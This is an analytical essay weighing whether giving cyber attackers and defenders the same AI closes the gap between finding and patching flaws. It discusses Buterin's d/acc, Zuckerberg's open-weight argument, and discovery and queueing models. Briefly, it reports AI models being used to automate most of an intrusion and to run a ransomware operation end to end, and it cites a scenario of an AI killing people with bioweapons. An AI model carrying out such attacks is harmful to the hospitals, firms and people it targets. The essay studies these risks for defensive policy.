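# Does Equal Access to AI Close the Gap Between Attackers and Defenders?

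## The claim that equal access closes the gap, and the terms needed to test it

AI models that read and write computer code can find security flaws in software, whether the user wants to repair a flaw or break in through it. Similarly, software that designs proteins can help a laboratory make a medicine or a toxin. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from such tools is a central question in deciding how widely companies should release powerful AI.

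One answer is *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. People often pair it with a simpler idea, that if attackers and defenders get the same AI at the same time, every new way to attack arrives with a new way to defend, so defenders need not fall behind. Critics reply that access alone does not make defenders safe. Defenders must still check what the AI produces, adopt it, and install the result on every system at risk, and AI may speed up those jobs far less than it speeds up the discovery of flaws.

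The disagreement is about time, and three terms are needed to state it precisely. *Warning time* runs from the moment defenders could know of a harmful capability to its first serious use against them. *Defence time* is how long defenders need, once they know of the capability, to put protection in place for the systems or people at risk. The *lead-time gap* is defence time minus warning time, and it is closed when it is zero or less.

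Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI model turns out to be good at finding one kind of flaw in the software that a chain of hospitals runs. Criminals first use such a flaw against the hospitals 20 days later, but the hospitals need 50 days to repair all their machines. The gap is 50 − 20 = 30 days, during which the criminals can get in. The clock starts when defenders could know about the model's ability, so if a security team misses the news for two weeks, those weeks count as defence time and don't extend its warning. Protection counts only where it is in place, so a hospital that has repaired 95 of its 100 machines still has a gap on the other five.

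### What Buterin argues

Buterin's case for d/acc began in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto". Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but argues that its direction matters as much as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but that the fix "requires intentional human effort". His examples are the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which got cheap because people worried about the climate paid for the research. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The last comes from *differential technology development*, the older effective altruist idea of promoting protective technologies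 and discouraging dangerous ones.

So the claim is that somebody must deliberately push defence ahead. In the same essay, Buterin considers a plan similar to equal access, which he calls "polytheistic AI", in which many companies build many AIs so that none grows much stronger than the rest. He doubts that this balance would last. Ethereum tries to keep any one program from running more than half of its network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45% only because people organised to bring it down. He expects superintelligent AIs to be harder to keep level, since the strongest might improve itself and get further ahead. He is writing about the balance between AIs rather than between attackers and defenders, but the same difficulty applies to the equal-access claim, because access that is equal on the day of release does not stay equal without effort.

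In the follow-up essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that dropping the "differential defensive" part of the programme leaves acceleration of everything by everybody. He writes that this might prevent a dictatorship by one faction, but would not solve the problem of a world where attacking is easier than defending and catastrophe is a constant risk. He adds that many enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" hold a moderate version of this position and pay too little attention to defence.

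AI safety researchers objected that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, nobody has time to build all these defences. Buterin found this objection the most compelling, and he replies with two measures. Lawmakers could make people liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. If that were too weak, governments could prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In the terms above, liability would shorten defence time by giving owners a reason to secure their machines before anyone attacks, and the cut would lengthen warning time. Neither measure depends on who has access to which model. Buterin calls both of them stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

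Buterin (2025) comes nearest to the simpler claim in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI races ahead in this scenario while everyone else's defences stay where they are, and he asks what would happen if both sides had the new powers. He is optimistic about software. A superb bug-finder that only attackers had would do a lot of damage in the short term, he argues, but if such tools are openly available, developers will end up running them on their own code and removing the bugs before release. He makes exceptions for flaws that arise because it is hard to specify what people want a program to do, and for components where security is not critical.

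This is a real argument for equal access, because nobody has to install a patch for a flaw that developers fix before release. But it applies only to unreleased code, and the hospitals in the example run code released years ago.

Buterin's biological argument depends much more heavily on installation. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. Each estimate assumes that the measure reaches people, with filters fitted in buildings, tests in use and treatments taken. He concedes that some readers will find this unrealistic on a short timeline, and often agrees with them. He argues, though, that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest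 can put lamps and filters in our buildings. That is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, but it doesn't support a claim about hospitals and water companies today, which have no robots to do this work.

Buterin adds three further conditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that don't all answer to the dominant AI; that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once; and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up. On this view, rough parity is necessary, but Buterin does not claim that it is sufficient.

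### Who makes the looser claim

Few people say outright that equal access is sufficient. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close in 2024 when he defended his company's practice of releasing AI models for anyone to download. Time quoted his argument about deliberate misuse, which was that as long as "everyone has access to similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. This argument relies on unequal resources, since it says that when both sides have similar models, the side with more computing power will prevail. It therefore holds only if the better-resourced side means well, and Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". It also assumes that computing power is what defenders lack, which is doubtful for a hospital that struggles because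 it cannot switch off its machines to update them.

Zuckerberg still wants advanced AI "broadly distributed", but in an August 2026 essay his main reason was now fear of what would happen if only a few controlled it (Fortune, 2026). That argument is about power, and it could be right even if equal access did nothing for defenders.

An essay on the blog The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a related belief, that safety is primarily a matter of speeding up defensive technologies until defence wins. It calls this "naive defensive acceleration". The essay treats Buterin's agenda as the best-known form of a wider enthusiasm for defensive technology, and finds similar language in the writing of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and in OpenAI's biodefence programme. It argues that people overclaim what innovation can do without political institutions. The word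 "naive" fits the wider enthusiasm better than it fits Buterin, who asks for liability rules and a treaty on hardware. Still, the essay's own example of the case for defensive acceleration, that security professionals should have state-of-the-art AI tools to patch flaws and counter attacks, shows how easily people can go from "give defenders good tools" to "defenders will be safe".

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

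Testing the claim on software requires four terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a program might reserve memory for a file name of 256 characters but never check the name's length. That missing check is a vulnerability because a longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully chosen one can make the computer run instructions hidden inside it.

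An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case the file with the malicious name. Finding the vulnerability is not enough to produce an exploit, because modern systems have safeguards that make an overflow crash the program harmlessly, and an attacker has to find a way around them.

A *patch* is a software change that removes the vulnerability, such as a new version of the program that checks the length. It protects only the systems where someone installs it. Every other copy remains vulnerable and arguably becomes easier to attack, since attackers can compare the old version with the new one and see what the developer changed.

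A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. If defenders could not have known about the flaw before the attack, warning time is zero and the gap equals the whole defence time. Equal access can help most in this case, because a tool that lets the developer find the flaw first allows defenders to start work earlier, perhaps months before any attack.

### Two chains of work

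The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, points out that an AI ability that lets attackers discover vulnerabilities quickly also lets defenders find and patch them first. This is true of the first step, finding the vulnerability, but attackers and defenders then have different work to do.

| Side | Step | What it involves | Does AI act on it directly? |
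|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Find | Search the code for flaws | Yes |
| Defender | Confirm | Show that the flaw is real and matters | Largely, though people often make the final judgement |
| Defender | Fix | Write a change that removes the flaw and breaks nothing else | Yes for the writing, partly for the checking |
| Defender | Release | Test the new version and send it to customers | Partly: AI can run tests, but the developer decides when to ship |
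| Defender | Install | Put the patch on every affected machine | Little: each owner must schedule it, and often restart the machine |
| Attacker | Find | Search the code, or study a published patch | Yes |
| Attacker | Build an exploit | Turn the flaw into a working attack | Yes |
| Attacker | Reach a target | Locate a machine that still has the flaw and get to it | Partly: AI can help scan for weak machines and steal passwords |

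The entries describe how AI affects the step itself. An AI agent with control of a company's computers could in principle also install patches, and some firms may allow it. For most owners, the obstacles are permission and the fear of breaking a working system.

In the hospital example, the 50 days of defence time might consist of 10 for finding, confirming and fixing the flaw and 40 for releasing and installing the patch, while the criminals might spend all their 20 days finding the flaw and building an exploit. If both sides get the same AI, which does the work on code ten times faster, defence time falls from 50 days to 41 and warning time falls from 20 days to 2, so the gap grows from 30 days to 39. If the criminals had instead spent 18 of their 20 days reaching the hospitals' network, which the AI doesn't speed up, warning time would still be about 18 days and the gap would shrink to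 about 23. The effect of equal access therefore depends on how much of each side's time goes into the steps that AI speeds up, which can only be found by measuring.

### Three meanings of "at the same time"

The word "simultaneous" in the equal-access argument covers three separate claims.

**Both sides can obtain the tool at the same time.** This condition can fail in favour of either side. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have begun to restrict certain products to vetted organisations, which can put defenders ahead. They also note that attackers can download capable *open-weight* models, whose files are available to anyone, and run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

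Equal access does not ensure that attackers and defenders use AI at the same time. Bengio and colleagues point to a barrier that only defenders face. There are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools, so organisations in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, find it hard to adopt them. A power company, for example, has to know that an automatic repair will not shut down a turbine, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can usually try another target.

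**Protection is in place by the time attacks come.** This is what closing the gap means. It can fail even when attackers and defenders get AI at the same moment and start using it at the same moment, as with the hospitals. It can also hold when both the access and the use come at different times. Most remote attacks can't reach a machine that its owner has disconnected from the network, whatever AI the attacker has and whether or not the defender has any.

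Buterin's own example of success is of this last kind. In the January 2025 essay, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket air-testers can detect it a day after scientists sequence it, and instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. But the outbreak ends within two months mostly because buildings had good air filters before the virus existed, and partly because about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive.

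## Why equal access might favour defenders or attackers

Researchers were debating whether cyber attackers or defenders have the natural advantage long before AI could write code. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed that debate and found nine arguments for each side. He then asked how better AI would change each argument, and concluded that the subject has too many aspects for a single answer.

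If attackers and defenders have the same model, some of their old advantages shrink and others grow. The arguments below are about which ones.

### The case for defenders

A developer has the *source code*, the version of a program that people write and read, while customers often receive only a compiled version made for machines. If a model finds more flaws when it sees more of the code, the same model should help the developer more than the attacker. It should also help the developer first, because the developer can scan the code before release, an advantage Buterin relies on. Lohn describes a similar advantage inside a company's network, where defenders can search a gigabyte of software on their own powerful machines. An intruder must either run a small model on the victim's computer or send the data out, and risks discovery either way.

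Better models weaken the first half of this argument. Anyone can read open-source software. For compiled programs, Guo, Potter and colleagues expect models to find flaws from partial information (*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, 2025). Happe, Cito and Wachter report that language models can already turn compiled programs back into source code (*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). Defenders still have a head start before release, though Lohn notes that business deadlines may push developers to ship early.

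Defenders also have an advantage because a developer can write a fix once and protect every customer who installs it. Lohn adds that defenders benefit from sharing what they learn, while attackers who share a technique on a forum also reveal it to defenders.

But a fix that is written once must still be installed on many machines with different owners, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy one. Attackers can also reuse their work. When many programs contain the same flawed component, as with the Log4j library, one exploit can work against many of them. The argument that defenders benefit from reusing a fix is strong for products that update themselves, such as web browsers, but weak wherever an owner has to act.

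The most hopeful argument for defenders is that a program nobody changes contains a finite number of flaws. Each sound fix removes one for good, so if defenders search well enough, even a brilliant attacker will eventually find nothing. Lohn takes this possibility seriously, and adds that developers may write more software with mathematical proofs that it lacks certain kinds of flaw. Such proofs have taken too much work for most purposes (Guo and colleagues note that seL4, the core of an operating system, needed tens of years of specialist labour), but AI may reduce that work.

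There is some evidence that defenders can now remove flaws much faster. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws remain, though, and developers keep adding code. If AI also speeds up the writing of software, as Lohn expects it might, developers could add flaws as quickly as they remove them. Even if the number of flaws falls, each fix is another patch for owners to install, so defenders have the most work while the flaws are being removed. A hospital benefits only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them and the hospital stops using the old versions.

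Finally, getting in is only the start of most attacks. An intruder may have to pass a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and copy data out without setting off a monitor, and a mistake at any point can reveal the attack. If an attack has four steps and the defender catches half of the attempts at each step, only one attempt in 16 gets through.

AI lets attackers try more often, which quickly overcomes odds of one in 16. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. To bring that back down to one in 16, the defender would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to about one in 1,550. Because an attempt must get past all four steps, this only requires catching about 84% of attempts at each step instead of 50%. Real attempts are also not independent, since defenders can learn from each failure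 which tools the attacker uses and where the attack comes from.

Layered defence therefore withstands a large increase in attacks if defenders improve at every layer. It fails where there is only one layer, as with Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information from a web server. It also fails where nobody monitors the network, and Lohn points out that small organisations cannot afford staff to do this around the clock.

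### The case for attackers

A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Lohn illustrates this with an attacker whose AI is much worse than the defender's. The defender's AI identifies and blocks a million attack techniques, while the attacker's finds only a thousand. If just one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker has a way in.

How likely this is depends on whether the two sides find the same techniques. Suppose the defender has blocked 99.9% of all existing techniques, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of them. The chance that all thousand are blocked is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker probably has at least one that works. To reduce the attacker's chance to 5%, the defender would have to block about 99.995%. But Lohn also considers the case in which a better AI finds everything that a worse one finds, and more. Then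 an attacker with a worse model than the defender's has no chance, and one successful flaw is enough only for an attacker whose model is at least as good.

With equal access, both sides run the same model. Guo and colleagues hypothesise that they may still find different flaws because AI output is partly random, so an attacker could exploit one set while the defender repairs another. It is also plausible that both sides would find mostly the same flaws, because copies of one model have the same tendencies and may search in the same places. In that case, a developer who runs the model first removes most of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would have found.

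Attackers can also work with less reliable tools than the power company in the earlier example, which has to know that a repair is safe. Guo and colleagues argue that defenders suffer from both false alarms, which disrupt normal work, and missed intrusions, which can undo the whole defence. Repairs written by AI therefore need extra checks, usually by people. Even experienced companies fail to catch faults. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses.

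Defenders have to deal with some of AI's mistakes even when someone else is using the AI. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data that billions of devices use, offered rewards for reports of security flaws. Happe and colleagues write that the share of valid reports fell from a long-run rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record, many of them AI-generated nonsense, and that the project stopped paying in early 2026. AI-assisted reports then became much better, which helps cURL's users, but the maintainers were still spending hours a day on the good ones.

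The strongest objection to the argument about mistakes is that it applies mostly to unreliable AI, and models are getting more reliable. Lohn thinks defenders may gain more from this than attackers. Attackers are already fast, while patching is often much slower than it needs to be, so a tool that made system owners confident in a fix could have an outsized effect. Failure can also hurt attackers. A spy with only one zero-day for getting a particular ministry's files may lose that zero-day by using it carelessly. Failure matters less to criminals who don't care whom they rob, so the asymmetry is strongest for them.

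Defenders have to buy tools through official procedures, test them, and get approval before they wipe a computer or shut down a service. Most attackers do none of this. Bengio and colleagues describe a shortage of standard quality tests, which lengthens the delay because each buyer has to work out from scratch whether a tool is safe. An organisation that takes a year to approve a tool will always be using a year-old model. Lohn concludes that faster AI progress benefits attackers more when bureaucracy determines how quickly defenders adopt tools, which is a problem for supporters of equal access.

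People can change these rules. Lohn suggests approving a whole product line in advance, so that new versions reach defenders at once, and letting staff make some urgent decisions alone. Bengio and colleagues write that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. A shared test for AI tools would spare thousands of buyers from repeating the same work. However, some checks exist because mistakes are dangerous, and Lohn expects delays to remain even with very advanced AI. To close the gap, defenders would have to shorten their procedures faster than new models shorten attacks, and giving everyone the same model would not make that happen.

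### Why several analyses favour attackers for now

*Marginal risk* is the extra danger that a new technology adds to what attackers could already do. To assess this risk, Guo and colleagues divided attacks and defences into stages and rated the evidence for AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. They found that defenders already use AI to test systems and detect attacks, but found no research on using AI to deploy fixes and no benchmark to measure it. They concluded that AI will probably benefit attackers more in the short term, and that the balance may later move towards defenders as they get early access to models and build more secure software.

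One of the paper's arguments is weaker than it looks. The paper lists defensive abilities that attackers can also use. For example, both sides can use a tool for finding flaws, and an agent that can install patches could install malicious software. Supporters of equal access already accept that both sides can use the same tools. The paper's conclusion rests on the asymmetries described above, particularly the slow deployment of fixes. Part of the evidence is also old, since the paper dates from April 2025 and the best models it considers are several generations behind today's.

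Happe and colleagues, who considered much stronger models in July 2026, also conclude that attackers gain in the short term, though AI may restore the balance later by giving poorer organisations security testing they could not previously afford. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that exploiting existing weaknesses takes less coordination than defending against everything. They add that AI itself favours neither side, and that which side benefits depends on access, how developers release a model, and the society around it.

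*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that attackers gain more, and proposes that defenders build attacking agents themselves to learn what such agents can do. For the same reason, companies already hire people to break into their systems.

These works agree, but they largely repeat the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements would be. Existing measurements give mixed results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for example, reports near-parity between AI attack and defence in live hacking contests, though the contests leave out most of the delays that defenders face in practice.

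### Are attackers slow to adopt AI too?

If criminals take as long as hospitals to change their habits, warning time may be longer than AI's abilities suggest, giving defenders time to catch up. Discussions among criminals provide evidence for this. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 160 discussion threads, which found that people mostly tried to use mainstream AI tools or get round their safeguards, and had very little success with products built for crime. The paper's own findings were similar.

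*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined fraud discussions on Dread, an underground forum, and sorted them into six stages. AI appeared mostly in the early stages, where people discuss tools and techniques. The stages in which criminals carry out a fraud and extract the money contained 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000, and the first mentions there came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. If the same is true of hacking, AI may speed up the preparation of attacks long before it speeds up the attacks themselves.

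But forums are a poor guide to the most capable groups, who have little reason to describe their methods there. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. As of February 2026 they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By July, according to Happe and colleagues, there was a documented ransomware operation, JadePuffer, that a language model had performed entirely. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.)

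Another weakness of the argument is that warning time depends on the fastest capable attacker, while protection is complete only when the slowest owner at risk has installed the fix. For slow adoption to close the gap, even the fastest serious attackers would have to be slower than the owners they target, and stay slower as the tools get easier to use. More plausibly, slow adoption may limit total damage for a while even though the gap is open, because if only a few groups use AI well, they can attack only so many victims. Automation would gradually remove that limit.

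### Has technology changed the balance before?

The other reason to doubt that attackers will pull ahead is historical. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that since the 1970s computing has become about ten million times cheaper and the internet, encryption and smartphones have arrived, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per head show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance bear the burden of proof. He suggests the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need secure computers, so a technology that helps either attack or defence affects both sides.

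This explanation fits rival states better than it fits ransomware gangs and hospitals, since hospitals don't attack anyone. War deaths are also a doubtful measure of the balance. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a balance that has shifted constantly through history, driven by social, economic and political changes as well as technology. Researchers also dispute how the balance affects war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the historical record shows the opposite of the conventional view on military technology and organisation.

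The cybersecurity record is more relevant, but it may reflect how much work defenders did. Tabarrok himself notes that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy. If the balance held because defenders kept spending more, it is not evidence that having the same computers as attackers would have been enough. A fifty-year chart also wouldn't show a three-month period in which criminals could break into hospitals, though that would be a disaster for the hospitals.

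Tabarrok's follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, explains why shifts in the balance might correct themselves. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any effective defence that cost less than the carrier. The more valuable the target, the more its owner can spend on protecting it.

This account fits navies well, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many companies are different. These "trailing-edge organizations", as it calls them, invest little in security, bear only part of the harm when their security fails, and cannot improve their defences in time. When criminals steal patients' records from a clinic, for example, much of the harm falls on the patients, so the clinic has less reason to pay for protection than its patients would like.

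The historical argument shows that equal access is enough only if defenders notice the danger, have a reason to invest in defence, and finish adapting before attackers act. Past stability is better evidence that defenders will notice and have a reason to invest than that they will adapt in time. It also counts against predictions of permanent collapse, and is compatible with the simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, in which growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

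### What each side should expect to see

Both sides of the debate agree that AI speeds up attack and defence, but they disagree about which steps will limit attackers and defenders. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes the same point formally, with security depending on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. *Cybersecurity AI* proposes three kinds of test: paired experiments under realistic constraints, measurements of how long attackers and defenders take, and test systems that gradually add obstacles such as staged patching and conflicts between programs.

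*Time-to-exploit* is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw it fixes, and is negative if exploitation came first. *Patch latency* is the time from the patch's release to its installation on affected systems. The table shows what attackers and defenders should each expect if they have the same models.

| What to measure | If equal access is enough for defenders | If attackers gain more |
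|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by separate runs of one model on the same code | Mostly the same flaws | Largely different flaws |
| Repeated searches of code that nobody is adding to | Each search finds fewer serious flaws | Better models keep finding more |
| Time-to-exploit and patch latency | Patch latency falls at least as fast | Time-to-exploit falls and patch latency barely moves |
| Contests with realistic obstacles to patching | Near-parity continues | Attackers pull ahead as obstacles increase |
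| Break-ins at small or slow organisations | They fall as expert help gets cheaper | They rise, even where the organisation has the same AI |

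## Mathematical models in which both sides speed up equally

Several researchers have used mathematical models of the contest between attackers and defenders to calculate what happens when both sides speed up by the same factor. Their results range from almost no successful attacks to an unlimited number. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether finding a flaw is as good as fixing it and whether AI also makes new flaws appear faster.

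### Two sides searching the same code

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* contains the simplest model. A program has n flaws, and an attacker and a developer search it separately. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the developer misses.

Suppose both sides search equally hard and each finds a share p of the flaws. The attacker finds n·p of them, and the chance that the developer missed any particular one is 1 − p. The expected number of flaws open to attack is therefore

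n·p(1 − p).

Suppose software has 100 flaws, and call a flaw open if the attacker finds it and the developer doesn't. Then 9 flaws are open when each side finds 10% of them, 25 when each finds half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. When both sides search poorly, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give the attacker more flaws to exploit. When both search well, the developer has already found nearly everything the attacker finds. Tools that take both sides from 25% to 50% therefore raise the number of open flaws from about 19 to 25, while tools that take both from 50% to 100% cut it to zero.

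Nobody knows how many flaws a large program has, so it is hard to tell where today's tools are on this curve. One way to estimate this is to compare searches. If two independent searches each find 50 flaws and 25 are the same, each has probably found about half of the total. Two runs of one AI model may not be independent, though, and if they miss the same flaws, their results could overlap heavily even when many flaws remain.

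The model also quantifies the attacker's advantage of needing only one way in. If the developer has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 10 will have, on average, one that the developer missed, with a ninth of the work.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Defenders do better than the formula predicts if both sides tend to find the same flaws. For example, if each side finds 50 flaws and the developer has found 80% of the attacker's, 10 are open instead of 25. Defenders do worse if developers add flaws during the search, because defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than developers write new ones.

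The model also doesn't account for when each side finds a flaw. A flaw that the attacker finds in January and the developer finds in June counts as harmless, although the attacker could have used it for five months. The model therefore can't measure the lead-time gap, and its prediction that defenders eventually win is only about which flaws each side finds.

Defenders win at high levels of effort because the number of flaws is finite. The same article models missiles fired at a ship, where an attacker can always fire more. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles, or 2.5, get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 25 get through, and the ship never starts to win as both sides fire more unless it can fill the air with interceptors. Phishing, in which criminals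 send messages that trick people into giving up passwords, may be more like missiles than like flaws, since a criminal can always send another message.

### When only some of the fixes arrive

The search model treats every flaw that the developer finds as closed, even where nobody has installed the patch. A small change to the formula corrects this. Let f be the share of the developer's discoveries for which a fix is in place in the field. The chance that the developer has closed off a flaw that the attacker found is then f·p, and the number open to attack is

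n·p(1 − f·p).

The table gives the result for 100 flaws.

| Share each side finds (p) | All fixes in place (f = 1) | 90% in place (f = 0.9) | Half in place (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

Installing fixes matters most when both sides search well, because when they search poorly the developer has little to install. As p approaches 100%, the number of open flaws approaches n(1 − f), which is 50 if half the fixes are in place. The number starts to fall only once p passes 1/(2f), so if f is one half or less, better search on both sides never helps defenders. Even if the developer uses the same AI model as the attacker and finds every flaw the attacker finds, the attacker can still use half of them when only half the fixes are installed.

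AI might also raise f. If search improves from 50% to 99% and installation from 50% of fixes to 90%, the number of open flaws falls from 37.5 to 10.8. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, reached a similar view with their own models of discovery, patching and exploitation. They found that advances in discovery may help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit-writing helps attackers more than automatic patch-writing helps defenders. They concluded that deploying patches faster could matter more than either.

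### Open flaws as a queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) accounts for time by treating open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Defenders have a limited number of people, so they patch at a constant rate however long the queue is. Attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open.

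In their example, 5 new flaws appear in each unit of time, say a week. Defenders patch 2.5 a week, and attackers exploit 2.5% of the open flaws each week. The queue of open flaws settles at the length where as many leave as join, a condition called flow balance. Defenders remove 2.5 a week, so attackers must remove the other 2.5, which happens when 100 flaws are open.

Yun and colleagues then assume that AI multiplies these rates by four, either for everyone or for the attack side alone. The last row of the table shows an additional case that their paper does not include.

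| What speeds up fourfold | New flaws per week | Patching capacity | Exploits by flow balance | Exploits as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| New flaws, patching and exploitation | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
| New flaws and exploitation | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |
| Patching and exploitation | 5 | 10 | just under 0.1 | – |

When everything speeds up fourfold, attackers still exploit half of all flaws, but four times as many flaws pass through the system. Yun and colleagues conclude that matching the attackers' speed may not be enough. They are right if the aim is to limit the number of break-ins per year. Cleaning up after a break-in takes staff time, and a hospital that could cope with one a year might not cope with four.

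The published figures don't satisfy flow balance, which requires every new flaw to be either patched or exploited in the long run. If attackers exploit 2.06 of the 5 new flaws each week, defenders must patch the other 2.94, but they can patch only 2.5. In the case where only the attack side speeds up, the published figure implies that the same team patches 6.77 flaws a week. Yun and colleagues calculate patches as new flaws minus exploits in another example, so the same calculation should work here. The published figures therefore can't be long-run averages of the model as the paper describes it.

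This problem doesn't change the direction of the result, because exploits rise exactly fourfold in both sets of numbers when everything speeds up fourfold. But that increase is linear, so the example doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that exploits can grow "superlinearly" even when attack and defence scale symmetrically. In the example, exploits grow faster than the speed-up only when defenders are left behind, and then they rise by a factor of 7 under flow balance and 6.4 in the published figures.

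In the model, the attackers' speed doesn't affect the number of exploits as long as defenders patch fewer flaws than appear. Every flaw ends in a patch or an exploit, so the number of exploits equals new flaws minus patches. If attackers were ten times slower, the queue would grow to 1,000 flaws, and they would still exploit 2.5 a week. In practice, owners retire old software and attackers ignore some flaws, so the model probably exaggerates the number of exploits when defenders fall behind.

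### Does AI make flaws appear faster?

The last row of the table shows the best outcome for defenders. New flaws still appear at 5 a week, but patching and exploitation both speed up fourfold, so defenders can patch up to 10 a week. On average, about one flaw is open at a time, and attackers exploit a tenth of the open flaws each week, so there are just under 0.1 exploits a week. The fourfold speed-up on both sides therefore multiplies exploits by 4 if flaws also appear four times faster, but divides them by about 26 if flaws appear at the original rate.

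In the queue model, a flaw can "appear" when a developer creates it or when somebody discovers it. If AI helps developers write four times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, four times as many flaws appear for as long as they keep up that pace. But if AI only helps people search existing code, the extra discoveries stop when the old flaws run out.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, separates the two. Each system in his model contains hidden flaws. Developers add new ones, and searching turns hidden flaws into known ones. The known flaws that need action go into a backlog, which a team clears at a limited rate. The backlog stays under control only if

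flaws found that need fixing, per week < flaws the team can fix, per week.

A company can therefore divide the number of flaws its team can fix in a given period by the number it receives now to work out how many times faster AI could make its searching before the team falls behind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software has 200 hidden flaws. Each week, searching finds 1% of them, or 2, and developers add 2 new ones, so the total stays at 200. Half of the flaws found need fixing, so the team receives 1 a week, and it can fix 4. Searching can therefore become four times as fast before the team falls behind.

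If AI makes searching eight times faster, the team receives about 8 flaws in the first week and the backlog starts to grow. But the number of hidden flaws is falling from 200 towards 25, so after about 11 weeks the team receives only 4 a week and the backlog peaks at about 18. The backlog is gone after about 25 weeks. The team's workload then falls back towards 1 flaw a week, because in the long run searching can't find more flaws than developers add.

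If AI also makes developers add flaws eight times faster, the number of hidden flaws stays at 200. The team receives 8 a week indefinitely, and its backlog grows by 4 every week.

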